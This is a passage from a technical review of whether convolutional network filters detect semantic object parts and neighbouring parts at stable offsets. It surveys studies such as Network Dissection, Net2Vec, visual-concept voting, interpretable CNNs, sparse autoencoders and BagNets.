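The wheel still scores far higher than the parts around it, so the gap doesn't come only from strict boxes or from AlexNet. But the neighbours no longer score close to zero. For cars, the average over seven such points rose from 38 to 58 when Wang and colleagues scored each part from its most favourable viewpoint. A filter that responds to headlights only from the front has a low AP over all photographs of cars, but in photographs taken from the front it could reliably fire alongside the filters for neighbouring parts.

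The researchers also clustered the activity of all filters at each position and treated each cluster as a detector. For bicycles, the best clusters scored 78 on wheels, 57 on seats, 55 on pedals and 30 on handlebars. These results suggest that a combination of filters carries information about the seat, which a search for single filters would miss. With a tolerance of 56 pixels, a peak well below the seat could still count as correct, so the comparison with the saddle's score of 4.6 is uncertain.

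Wang and colleagues then labelled vehicles much more densely. On 13 bicycle parts, the best single filters averaged 75, by far the highest among the five vehicles with a reported average, and the clusters averaged 83. On 35 car parts, the best single filters averaged 36 and the clusters 53. Filters that respond to pieces of parts score better with dense labels, because more of those pieces have their own label. Several clusters usually matched each part, typically covering different and partly overlapping pieces of it.

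### What people saw in the filters

Because no list of labels is complete, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also approached the question from the side of the filters. For each filter's ten strongest responses to a class, two expert annotators decided whether at least seven of the highlighted areas showed the same thing. If so, they named it. On average over the 16 classes, the 256 filters divided as follows:

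| What the filter responded to | Share of filters |
|---|---|
| A semantic part | 7% |
| Background, such as grass or road | 3% |
| Something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together | 10% |
| Nothing systematic | 78% |

The remaining 2 per cent or so were unclear. The two annotators agreed on 79 per cent of the questions that both saw, but two people answering at random in the proportions above would agree about 62 per cent of the time, because "nothing systematic" is by far the most common answer.

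For a typical class, about 18 of the 256 filters respond to parts. The annotators found filters for 59 of the 105 labelled parts and for 29 parts that PASCAL-Part does not label. Together, these average between five and six parts per class, with roughly three filters for each part. If one filter responds to a part, other filters are likely to respond to parts of the same class, but many of them will respond to the same part rather than a neighbouring one.

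The annotators found filters for the bicycle's hub, spokes and tyre, which are all pieces of the wheel. This supports the 2017 wording of the neighbour assumption, which counts a part's own sub-regions as its neighbours. They also found filters for the frame, which lies next to the wheel. PASCAL-Part does not label the frame, so the detection scores alone suggest somewhat fewer bicycle part filters than there are. For horses, the annotators added the belly, forehead and shoulder to the labelled parts.

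These judgements are much less strict than the detection test. A filter has to be consistent only in its ten strongest responses to a class, while AP depends on every instance of the part and every false alarm. That explains why people found 59 of the labelled parts, compared with only 34 in the detection test.

Twenty-four parts passed both tests, and ten passed only the detection test. Of those ten, four were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower names such as "belly" and "back", and four were views of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus. These regions are large, as we would expect if size helped them pass.

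Wang and colleagues estimated, more roughly, that about 30 per cent of the filters in VGG-16 responded to patches that looked alike, compared with about 70 per cent of the clusters. Looking alike is a different standard from showing a part that people can name, but most single filters fail by either standard.

One filter in AlexNet responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that these parts may have something in common that people don't recognise. The filter's neighbours change with the class, which is a problem for the neighbour assumption. A car's wheel lies below a wing and a cow's leg below a belly, so we can infer little about the filter's neighbours in photographs of cows from its neighbours in photographs of cars. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by building a separate graph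 for each class.

### The filters that matter most

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each filter's map to zero in turn to find the filters the network relies on most. They counted a filter as discriminative if this lowered the class score by more than twice the standard deviation over all 256 filters. On average, nine filters per class qualified. The average class score with all filters in place was 69.2. Removing the nine discriminative filters together lowered it by 48.6, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by only 28.8.

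Of the discriminative filters, 40 per cent, or about four per class, responded to semantic parts, nearly six times the share among all filters. Another 30 per cent responded to things such as pieces or groups of parts, 4 per cent to background and 18 per cent to nothing systematic. The filters the network depends on are thus much easier to interpret than the rest, but fewer than half of them respond to a part that people name.

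The most discriminative filters respond to different parts in different classes. In bicycles, the top five all respond to the wheels, some specifically to the bottom of the wheel. In cats, most respond to the head. In horses, they respond mainly to the legs and other parts of the body, and in cars their responses are spread over the whole vehicle.

When filters cluster on a cat's head, several respond close to any peak there, so short, steady displacements are easy to find. A peak on a paw has few influential filters near it. The filters that most reliably fire with it may be on the head, and their displacement from the paw changes whenever the cat sits down or stretches. A method that keeps only peaks with stable displacements from other peaks will therefore tend to favour the head, even if the paw peaks are equally genuine. It can map the face in detail and find almost nothing below the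 neck.

The fact that many filters respond to the head does not mean that each part of the head has its own filter. The fifth layer's scores for cats' ears and eyes are low, so the filters that respond to the head may overlap considerably in what they detect. Filters that each respond to most of the face could still produce several peaks in a stable arrangement on it.

To see which parts matter for classification, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out one part at a time in the photographs and measured the fall in the class score. The fall correlated with the part's AP in the detection test (0.65), which suggests that networks acquire filters for the parts most useful for classification. But it correlated even more strongly with the part's size (0.87). Blacking out a large part removes more of the picture, so part size may account for some of the relation between usefulness and detection.

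Two proposed explanations for why some parts matter more than others are that they are visible in most photographs of the class and that they look much the same from one object to the next. The wheels of buses are often hidden in PASCAL photographs, and the network relies more on the windows. Photographs of cats and dogs are often close-ups that leave out the body. If this is right, whether a part has a filter depends partly on how people photograph the object, and being next to a well-detected part makes no difference.

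Later work on birds found a similar concentration on the head. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines models that first predict named attributes, such as the colour of a wing, and then use them to predict the species. When the training labels described whole species rather than individual photographs, 80 per cent of the peaks for head attributes landed near the head, but only 18 per cent of those for body attributes landed near the body. The models predicted attributes of the body, wing and tail mostly from the head. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59 per cent for the head and 46 for the body, but only 8 for the tail and 4 for the legs.

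These models learned from named attributes, unlike the networks whose filters were counted. But they show that a network can predict something about a bird's tail without any peak on the tail, because birds of the same species have similar heads and tails. Information about a neighbouring part is therefore not enough to show that the part has a filter of its own, which requires a peak on that part.

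The location of a filter's peak isn't enough to show that the filter detects a part, because a peak on the tail could depend on information from elsewhere on the bird. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) proposes measuring such dependence by comparing how well features from the correct part and features from other parts predict an attribute. It then repeats the comparison with the rest of the object masked early enough that no information can leak in. A similar comparison at the peaks of CNN filters would test for this dependence, which AP does not measure.

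### Newer networks and newer labels

Better part labels are now available for such a count. *PACO* (2023) has 456 labels that each combine an object with a part, because the same part can look very different on different objects. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) labels parts in all 1,000 ImageNet categories, up from 158 in the earlier PartImageNet. Nobody appears to have repeated the count of single filters on these datasets, so the figures for AlexNet and VGG-16 remain the most detailed available.

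Later CNNs show some of the same pattern. In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), the labels that best fit a ResNet-50's units progress from colours in the early layers to textures and materials in the middle and objects towards the end, much as the scores for parts rise with depth in AlexNet. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes similarly uneven coverage in a ResNet studied with Network Dissection, a method for matching units to labelled image regions. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while up to 37 units matched "airplane". That share cannot be compared directly with 34 out of 105, because the concepts include colours, textures and scenes as well as parts.

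Convolutional networks can find many neighbouring parts at once with the right training, so the low scores are not a general limit of these networks. *Dictionary-based Framework for Interpretable and Consistent Object Parsing* (2025) describes a system that learns from part labels. Its predicted parts overlapped the marked ones in PartImageNet by 67.8 per cent on average with a ResNet-50, and by 70.3 per cent with ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network. The filter counts concern networks with ordinary training on object categories, which doesn't require them to find many neighbouring parts.

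Comparisons between networks of different sizes also need care. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched learned features of two vision transformers to attributes that people had labelled. Small groups of features matched the attributes better than single features did, as in the genetic algorithm's results for filters and parts. But a larger pool of candidates raises the score even if the features mean nothing, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder. VGG-16 has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer and AlexNet has 256, so some of VGG-16's two-point lead may come from having more filters to choose from. Running the same search on untrained networks would show how much of the lead this explains.

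Anyone repeating the count would also have to decide whether the same filter must match a part in every image. *DisParQ* (2026), which learns part concepts from large vision models, reports a score for each option on the 40 part labels of PartImageNet. The first score picks the best-matching concept separately in each image. The second averages each concept's overlap with a part over all the relevant images, then picks the concept with the highest average. Testing whether a part filter implies filters for the neighbouring parts requires the second kind of score, because those filters have to be the same from one image to the next.

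Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari later built a detector specifically for parts in *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*. It uses the appearance of each part, the class and appearance of the whole object, and a prediction of where the parts should lie within it. This raised the mean AP on PASCAL-Part by 5 points over part appearance alone. The usual arrangement of parts therefore helps in finding them, but this detector gets that information from a module trained for the purpose, so the gain doesn't show that an ordinary classifier has learned it.

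## Filters with several stimuli, and parts spread over several filters

The neighbour assumption is that if one filter responds to a bicycle's wheel, another responds to its saddle. This requires filters and parts to correspond at least roughly one to one. A polysemantic filter, which responds to several unrelated things, breaks this correspondence. So does a distributed representation, in which a combination of filters, rather than any single one, represents a part.

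A peak in a polysemantic filter is weaker evidence that a particular part is present. If a filter responds to both wheels and dogs' faces, its peak alone doesn't show which is in the photograph or which neighbouring parts to expect. Knowing the object's category helps, because few photographs of cars contain a dog's face, but not if both stimuli are on the same object.

A distributed representation weakens the inference from a part to a particular companion filter. Suppose that eight filters each respond to 60 per cent of saddles, independently of one another. For 95 per cent of saddles, at least three of the filters will respond, so the layer rarely misses a saddle. But if we chose one of the eight as the companion of a wheel filter, it would not respond to 40 per cent of saddles.

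### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared every filter in a layer with a large set of labelled concepts. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, including 234 kinds of object part. For each filter, they find the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole collection. They then enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and mark the region where the filter exceeds that value. The score of filter $k$ for concept $c$ is the intersection of the marked and labelled regions divided by their union:

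$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the marked region in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the labelled region. A filter counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04.

This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8 per cent of their area. But it is harder to reach for small parts, because every filter marks the same share of positions. If a part covers less than 0.02 per cent of the pixels, a filter that marks 0.5 per cent of them can't reach 0.04 even if it covers the part completely. The method may therefore miss some filters for small parts.

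The share of part filters is low. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports what people saw in the filters of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. In the fifth layer, 194 of the 256 filters had a description that raters accepted. Of these, 114 responded to objects and 16 to parts, or about 6 per cent of the layer. The rest of the 194 responded to textures, scenes, colours or materials. The fourth layer had 17 part filters out of 384, and the first two layers had none.

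*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar imbalance in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The 512 filters in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object but only 22 kinds of part. The number of parts peaked at 25, two layers earlier.

Both networks learned to recognise scenes, a task that produced weaker part detectors in the comparison by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues. Bau and colleagues found a different balance in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. One of its middle layers had 41 filters that matched parts and 19 that matched objects.

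Network Dissection also hides polysemantic filters, because it keeps only the best label for each filter. One filter in GoogLeNet responds to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets, but the method counts each as a detector for a single concept.

The method does, however, provide good evidence that filters are more than arbitrary units. At each position, AlexNet's fifth layer produces 256 values, which define a point in a space with one axis per filter. Zhou and colleagues rotated these axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. If most directions in this space had a clear meaning, the rotation would have made little difference.

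But the rotation loses no information, and if the next layer reverses it, the network will classify every image exactly as before. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above a rotated representation, accuracy rose from 50.3 to 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 without the rotation. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and contain the same information about where the parts are, while only one has many filters for parts. The neighbour assumption could be true of one and false of the other, so we can't infer it from how well a network recognises objects.

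When 20 of the layer's 512 filters in the scene-trained VGG-16 were set to zero, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent (chance is 50). Accuracy over all scene categories hardly changed. The four most important filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The representation of a ski resort is therefore spread over tens of filters rather than hundreds.

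### How much a combination improves on one filter

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used the Broden images to compare combinations of filters with the best single filter for each concept. They trained one weight for each filter in the layer. At every position, they added up the weights of the filters that exceeded their thresholds and passed the total through a function $\sigma$ that converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

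$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb 1\big[A_k(x)>T_k\big]\Big)$$

$A_k(x)$ is the activation of filter $k$, $T_k$ is its threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The position counts as part of the concept if the result is above one half. A second test used weights trained on each filter's average activation to decide whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image.

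In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7 per cent of concepts when marking regions, and for 88.1 per cent when classifying images. Most exceptions either had few training examples or were objects that covered less than 1 per cent of the image. Across several networks trained with labels, combinations improved performance by a factor of two to four, and the improvement was even larger in networks trained without labels.

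Performance at marking object parts peaked at eight filters, compared with 16 for whole objects. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the decline beyond eight to the difficulty of training on small regions, so a part may involve more than eight filters. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses both the full version of their method and a 16-filter version as baselines, along with the single filters of Network Dissection.

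The combination marks each position in a region using only the filters' values at that position. If eight filters together mark a wheel, they do so through their responses on the wheel itself. This fits the 2017 wording of the neighbour assumption, in which companion filters respond at similar map positions, but it provides no evidence of a filter for the saddle.

The second test ignores position, and in it a filter for one part can help detect a neighbouring part. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights for different concepts by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. The concept closest to "wheel" was "bicycle" (0.86) for marking regions and "headlight" (0.66) for classifying images. A filter for headlights is useful for deciding whether a photograph contains a wheel because the two often appear together. This co-activation does not show whether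 the displacement between them is stable.

Fong and Vedaldi also looked at individual photographs. In many photographs of dogs and trains, the best single filter for the object did not overlap with it at all, often because the filter never exceeded its threshold. These failures don't show up in a score for the whole collection. The company claim requires a particular filter to respond whenever its part is present. If this inconsistency is common among part filters too, the claim will often fail even when the layer as a whole represents the neighbouring part.

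The evidence on polysemantic filters is harder to interpret. One filter in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and some filters were the best match for many concepts and others for none. But there were 682 concepts and only 256 filters, so some concepts had to share a filter. The torso filter may also be responding to a single kind of thing, the torsos of grazing animals, for which people have no single word.

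For 82 per cent of concepts in the fifth layer, the filters that performed well alone still tended to have larger positive weights in the combination. A good wheel filter is therefore a reasonable starting point for finding the network's representation of wheels, but it is not enough on its own.

### Clusters of activation vectors

The clusters that Wang and colleagues tested as part detectors in 2015 are patterns over all the filters in a layer. After the fourth pooling step, VGG-16 has a vector of 512 values at each position. Wang and colleagues scaled these vectors to length one, collected them from photographs of one kind of vehicle at a time, and grouped similar ones regardless of position. They called each group a visual concept and, after merging similar groups, had between 176 and 257 for each kind of vehicle.

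A visual concept "fires" where the vector lies close enough to the group's centre. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, tested how well visual concepts detect marked points such as wheels and headlights. These are the mean APs for each vehicle, where the last column is a classifier trained on the labelled points:

| Vehicle | Best single filters | Best visual concepts | Trained classifier |
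|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 |

Visual concepts score between 4 and 10 points higher than single filters. They had the advantage of coming from photographs of the vehicle in question, while the filters were learned for a thousand ImageNet categories. The number of candidates does not explain the difference, since the layer has 512 filters to choose from. The trained classifier used the same vectors and scored higher still, so the layer contains information about parts that neither single filters nor visual concepts capture well.

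Scaling the vectors to length one was crucial. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector's direction, meaning the relative strengths of the filters, carries the visual information, not its length. If so, the height of a single filter's peak is a poor guide to what is in the image, because it depends on both direction and length.

Visual concepts do not match named parts one to one either. Most responded to a single part, or to two or three that looked alike, such as a car's side window and front window. Some responded to the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains.

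A single filter in the next layer could do the work of a visual concept. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between a vector $f$ and a centre $v$ is

$$\lVert f-v\rVert^2=2(1-f\cdot v)$$

A convolutional filter one cell wide computes the product $f\cdot v$. Wang and colleagues use this to add the visual concepts to the network as extra units. A part that has no filter in one layer could have one in the next, if training produced the right weights.

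### Visual concepts that vote for a part

Giving up the single filter doesn't mean giving up stable displacements. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects*, used visual concepts to locate parts of vehicles, including parts hidden behind something else. They trained only on photographs of unobstructed vehicles with marked parts. For each part, the method works as follows:

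1. Wherever the part is marked, find the position within 120 pixels of it where a given visual concept matches best, and record the offset from there to the part.
2. Keep the offsets that occur more often than average. They lie on a 15×15 grid with 16 pixels between neighbouring cells.
3. Measure how much better the visual concept matches near the part than far away from it.
4. Repeat this for every visual concept, and keep the 45 that produce the fewest false alarms.

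In a new photograph, each visual concept that fires votes for the part at its usual offsets. One that represents the top of a wheel, for instance, votes for a wheel centred slightly below it. The strength of a vote for offset $\Delta$ is

$$0.3\,S+0.7\,\log\frac{\mathrm{Fr}(\Delta)}{U}$$

where $S$ measures how strongly the match favours the part being present, $\mathrm{Fr}(\Delta)$ is the frequency of the offset in training, and $U$ is the average frequency. The method sets negative votes to zero and adds up the rest. A visual concept that doesn't fire therefore adds nothing, but it doesn't count against the part. This is what allows the method to find a wheel that is half hidden behind a table.

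When Wang and colleagues supplied the true size of the vehicle, voting reached a mean AP of 59.8. The best single visual concepts reached 30.6, and a classifier that used the visual concepts at only one position reached 40.4, so much of the improvement seems to come from collecting evidence around the part.

When the method had to estimate the size itself, its mean AP was 53.1. The next table compares the method with Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, trained to find the same parts. In the occluded images, other objects were pasted over the vehicles.

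| Share of the vehicle covered | Faster R-CNN | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 53.1 |
| 20–40% | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 40–60% | 28.2 | 28.6 |
| 60–80% | 19.2 | 20.1 |

Voting loses less accuracy than Faster R-CNN as more of the vehicle is hidden, but its small lead at the heaviest level of occlusion depends on including bicycles. At that level, voting scored 54.3 on bicycles against 37.7 for Faster R-CNN, and 9.5 on buses against 21.4. Without the bicycles, voting would average 13.2 and Faster R-CNN 15.5.

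Some votes come from the part itself and others from its surroundings. Each part is a box 100 pixels wide, so its sides are 50 pixels from its centre. When Wang and colleagues reduced the search radius from 120 to 56 pixels, so that most votes came from within the box, the AP fell by only 4.5 points. Most of the detection accuracy therefore appears to come from pieces of the part, with a smaller contribution from its neighbours. The neighbours probably matter more when the part is hidden, but this comparison used unobstructed vehicles.

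This is good evidence for the stability claim as restated for visual concepts. It is not evidence that every part has neighbours at stable offsets, because the method picks the 45 most useful of about 200 visual concepts for each part, and some of the others had widely scattered offsets. Vehicles are also rigid, so stable offsets should be easier to find on them than on cats.

*DeepVoting* (2017) builds the same idea into a network by adding a convolutional layer with filters 15 cells wide. Training on labelled parts sets this layer's weights, which then represent how often each visual concept appears at each offset. The network learns how the parts are arranged, but it has a layer designed for this and is trained with part labels, which ordinary classifiers never receive.

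### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A layer has only a few hundred channels, while the images may contain many more features worth representing. This is one reason to expect polysemantic filters and distributed features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks handle this by giving each feature its own combination of filters and letting the combinations overlap.

If each feature activates two of four filters, A, B, C and D, the filters can represent six features, because there are six possible pairs. For example, a wheel might activate A and B, a saddle A and C, and a dog's face B and D. If only one of these features is present at a position, the active pair identifies it. If a saddle and a dog's face coincide, all four filters are active, which also matches the pattern for a wheel. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and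 colleagues at Anthropic trained small neural networks and found that they stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare enough.

A convolutional layer has a separate set of values at each position. The wheel and saddle of the same bicycle usually occupy different positions, so in principle they can share a filter without confusion. In the example, filter A peaks on both. B responds to the wheel and C to the saddle, and the displacement between their peaks is as stable as the bicycle's shape allows. The company and stability claims therefore hold for B and C even though B also responds to dogs' faces, so a filter can have stable neighbours without standing for only one thing.

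If superposition is correct, it should be possible to find better units than filters by separating the overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by approximating the vector $a$ of all channel values at a position as

$$a\approx b+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the combination of channels that represents feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total of the $z_i$, so only a few features are active at once. There are usually many more features than channels. Clustering is a more restrictive version of the same idea, in which one cluster centre has to describe each position.

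In 2024, Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Researchers already knew of single filters in these layers that respond to curves at particular orientations, but some orientations seemed to be missing. The autoencoders recovered curve detectors that filled some of these gaps, and split some polysemantic filters into features with clearer meanings. This supports the idea that filters are not always the natural units of a CNN.

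However, curves in early layers are not object parts, and it has not been established whether features recovered from later layers come in spatially consistent groups. A sparse autoencoder normally treats each position separately, so its training neither rewards nor penalises stable displacements between features. But each recovered feature has its own map, so we could measure displacements between the peaks of two maps as we would for filters, using peaks from mismatched photographs as a baseline. The test would also have to exclude pairs of features that respond to the same part, since an autoencoder may divide "wheel" into several narrower features.

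### Networks trained to have part filters

Researchers have also tried to make filters more interpretable by changing how the network is trained. If the resulting filters respond to single parts, this shows that such a network is possible and how accurately it can classify. It doesn't show that ordinary networks have single-part filters, because the added training objective directly rewards such filters.

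Quanshi Zhang, Ying Nian Wu and Song-Chun Zhu introduced interpretable CNNs in 2018. The training loss compares each feature map of a high-layer filter with a set of ideal maps. The set has one map for each possible position of a single compact peak, and one map with no activation. The loss is lower when the filter's maps clearly match a single-peak map for images of its assigned category and the map with no activation for other images. The network also suppresses activation far from the main peak.

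This loss rewards a single peak, wherever it lies. It doesn't directly require the peak to fall on the same part in every photograph, and it doesn't compare the positions of different filters, so it doesn't enforce the neighbour assumption. A compact peak also fits some parts poorly. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* that the loss restricts filters to ball-like areas.

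Two methods from 2021 assign a group of filters to each concept. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, divide the filters of every layer into groups before training. They add three terms to the loss:

- The group term penalises filters in the same group for being active in different regions of an image.
- The spatial term penalises activation far from the centre of a filter's active region.
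- The weight term favours solutions in which a few groups have large weights and the others have small ones.

They counted detectors the way Network Dissection does. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the total over five layers rose from 130 to 185 distinct concepts, but the weight term alone brought it to 173, so most of the improvement did not depend on making filters overlap. On ImageNet, the total rose only from 136 to 141. The counts also include colours, textures and whole objects, so they don't show how many of the new detectors respond to parts.

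Varshneya and colleagues say accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent in each case, but their ImageNet figures show slightly larger losses. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.30 to 55.09 per cent, and VGG-16's from 71.79 to 70.55. On scenes, AlexNet lost 0.7 points and VGG-16 lost nothing.

Shen and colleagues let the groups form during training. They measure how similar two filters are by how closely their feature maps correlate across images. Their loss rewards high similarity within a group relative to the group's similarity to all filters. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and regrouping the filters. Each filter in a group should cover almost the whole part or region, and different groups should cover different regions, one of which may be the background.

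Their accuracy figures for VGG-16, in per cent, include the interpretable CNN of 2018. In the first two columns the network only has to tell one category from other images, and in the last it has to tell several animals apart.

| Network | PASCAL-Part, single animals | CUB200-2011 birds | PASCAL-Part, several animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.66 | 99.86 | 89.71 |
| Interpretable CNN | 95.39 | 96.51 | 91.60 |
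| Compositional CNN | 97.12 | 99.27 | 87.51 |

On the birds, the interpretable CNN made about 25 times as many errors as the ordinary network, and the compositional CNN made about five times as many. With several animals, the interpretable CNN was the most accurate of the three. The effect of interpretable filters on accuracy therefore depends on the task.

To measure consistency, Shen and colleagues calculated what share of a filter's active area fell on each labelled region. For birds, these regions were the head, torso, legs, tail and background. They then computed the entropy of the shares, which is zero if the filter always responds to the same region and highest if its active area is spread evenly over all the regions. Among networks whose filters covered the same amount of the image, the compositional CNN was more consistent than both the ordinary network and the interpretable CNN.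 They did not measure displacements between groups, so the result is relevant to the part claim but not the stability claim.

As a baseline, they shuffled feature maps between images, so that a filter's response was unrelated to the photograph. Their most surprising result was that the filters of ordinary networks were barely more consistent than these shuffled maps. If this were true of every filter, peaks would be almost useless for locating parts.

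But the result averages over all the filters in a layer, which could hide a minority of good part filters. Shen and colleagues also reset the layer they measured in the VGG and ResNet networks and retrained it on the small datasets of animals or faces. Simon, Rodner and Denzler had found that a network trained only on bird photographs located bird parts much less accurately than one trained on ImageNet. The DenseNets, a later family of CNNs, are a fairer test because only they kept their ImageNet filters in the measured layer.

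## Whether networks use the arrangement of parts

The peaks of two filters can keep a stable displacement even if no later layer uses it. Testing whether a network depends on the arrangement requires changing the positions while keeping the rest of the activations the same, then measuring the effect on the output. The accuracy gains from Simon and Rodner's constellations don't show whether a network depends on the arrangement, because their classifier received patches cropped around the selected peaks, not the displacements between them.

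### Throwing positions away, layer by layer

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) ran such a test on a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They took the feature maps of one layer at a time, removed the information about position, and trained a linear classifier on what remained. The classifier had to recognise 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs.

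They removed the position information in two ways. Max pooling kept only the highest value on each map, which reduced the fifth layer's 256 maps of 6×6 cells to 256 numbers. Shuffling kept all the values but moved them to random positions, using a new permutation for each image. All the filters' values at one position moved together, so shuffling preserved which filters had responded at the same place. The table gives the mean AP.

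| Layer | Positions intact | Shuffled | Highest value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

Shuffling lowers the score by 40 per cent in the first layer and 9 per cent in the fifth. Even these losses overstate the value of position, because pooling scores higher than shuffling in every layer although it keeps less information (the pooled values can be computed from the shuffled maps). Some of the loss from shuffling must therefore come from the difficulty of training a linear classifier on inputs whose order changes from image to image. In layers 3 and 4, pooling even scores higher than the intact maps, probably because the classifier has far fewer weights to fit with only about 5,000 training photographs. On the thousand categories of ImageNet, pooling the fifth layer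 lowered accuracy only from 43.2 to 41.5 per cent, so the small number of classes doesn't explain the result either.

Detection, however, which requires a box around each object, depends on the positions of the peaks. Pooling the fifth layer, which discards those positions, cut the mean AP for detection from 47.6 to 25.4. Replacing every positive value with 1, which keeps the positions but discards the heights of the peaks, cut it only to 45.7. A box around the front half of a horse contains many of the same peaks as a box around the whole horse, but at different places within the box, so a detector needs the positions to reject the box that fits badly.

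AlexNet may use the arrangement of parts when it classifies, since the linear classifier replaced the network's own later layers. AlexNet's sixth layer has a separate weight for each filter at each of the 36 positions, so it can use position. Its features score 71.7, about six points more than the fifth layer's, but how much of this improvement depends on position is unknown.

Shuffling the fifth layer moves large regions of the image around intact. In a similar network, Zhou and colleagues found that a filter at this depth responds to a region about 70 pixels wide. A filter for dogs' faces may respond only when the eyes are above the nose. If so, the network has used the arrangement before the shuffling, and shuffling can't undo that. Shuffling does less harm in higher layers, which could mean either that arrangement matters less there or that each response there already reflects more of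 it.

### Networks that cannot use arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network in which filters can't absorb much arrangement. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, so that each value in the top layer depends on a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network converts the 2,048 values at each position into a score for every class and averages the scores over all positions:

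$$\ell_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} w_c\cdot f(x_u)$$

Here $x_u$ is the patch at position $u$, $f(x_u)$ is its list of 2,048 values, $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, and $N$ is the number of positions. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so rearranging the patches wouldn't change the score. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would count as better evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

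With 17-pixel patches, the network included the correct class among its five best guesses for 80.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, which matches AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it did so for 87.6 per cent. The most influential patches often showed small, distinctive details, such as the beak for flamingos. For the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for photographs, they showed fingers against a greenish background.

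BagNets show that filter responses can have a stable arrangement that the network doesn't use at all. If one of a BagNet's filters responded to hubs and another to pedals, their peaks would match the layout of the bicycle in every photograph. The company and stability claims would both be true of that pair, but the network's output can't depend on how the patches are arranged.

A BagNet's accuracy shows that a network can do as well as AlexNet without using arrangement over more than 17 pixels, but not that AlexNet works this way. Brendel and Bethge therefore also tested ordinary networks, using an algorithm that generates an image with nearly the same filter statistics as a photograph but a scrambled layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent on these images, many of which people found hard to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, for reasons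 that are not fully understood, so this result is specific to VGG.

In another test, they masked patches of an image one at a time, added up the resulting drops in the class score, and compared the total with the drop from masking all the patches at once. For a BagNet, the two agree as long as the patches are far enough apart:

$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

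where $\delta_i$ is the change that masks patch $i$. If a network used the combination of a wheel and a saddle, the two sides would differ. In VGG-16, they agreed well for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant patches.

A network can pass the masking test perfectly and still depend on where the parts are. A classifier that gives every pixel its own weight and adds up the results would pass, because each patch contributes a fixed amount whatever the others contain, but scrambling the image would ruin its score. The masking test can show that VGG-16 hardly combines evidence from distant patches, but only the scrambled layouts show that it can often do without their positions.

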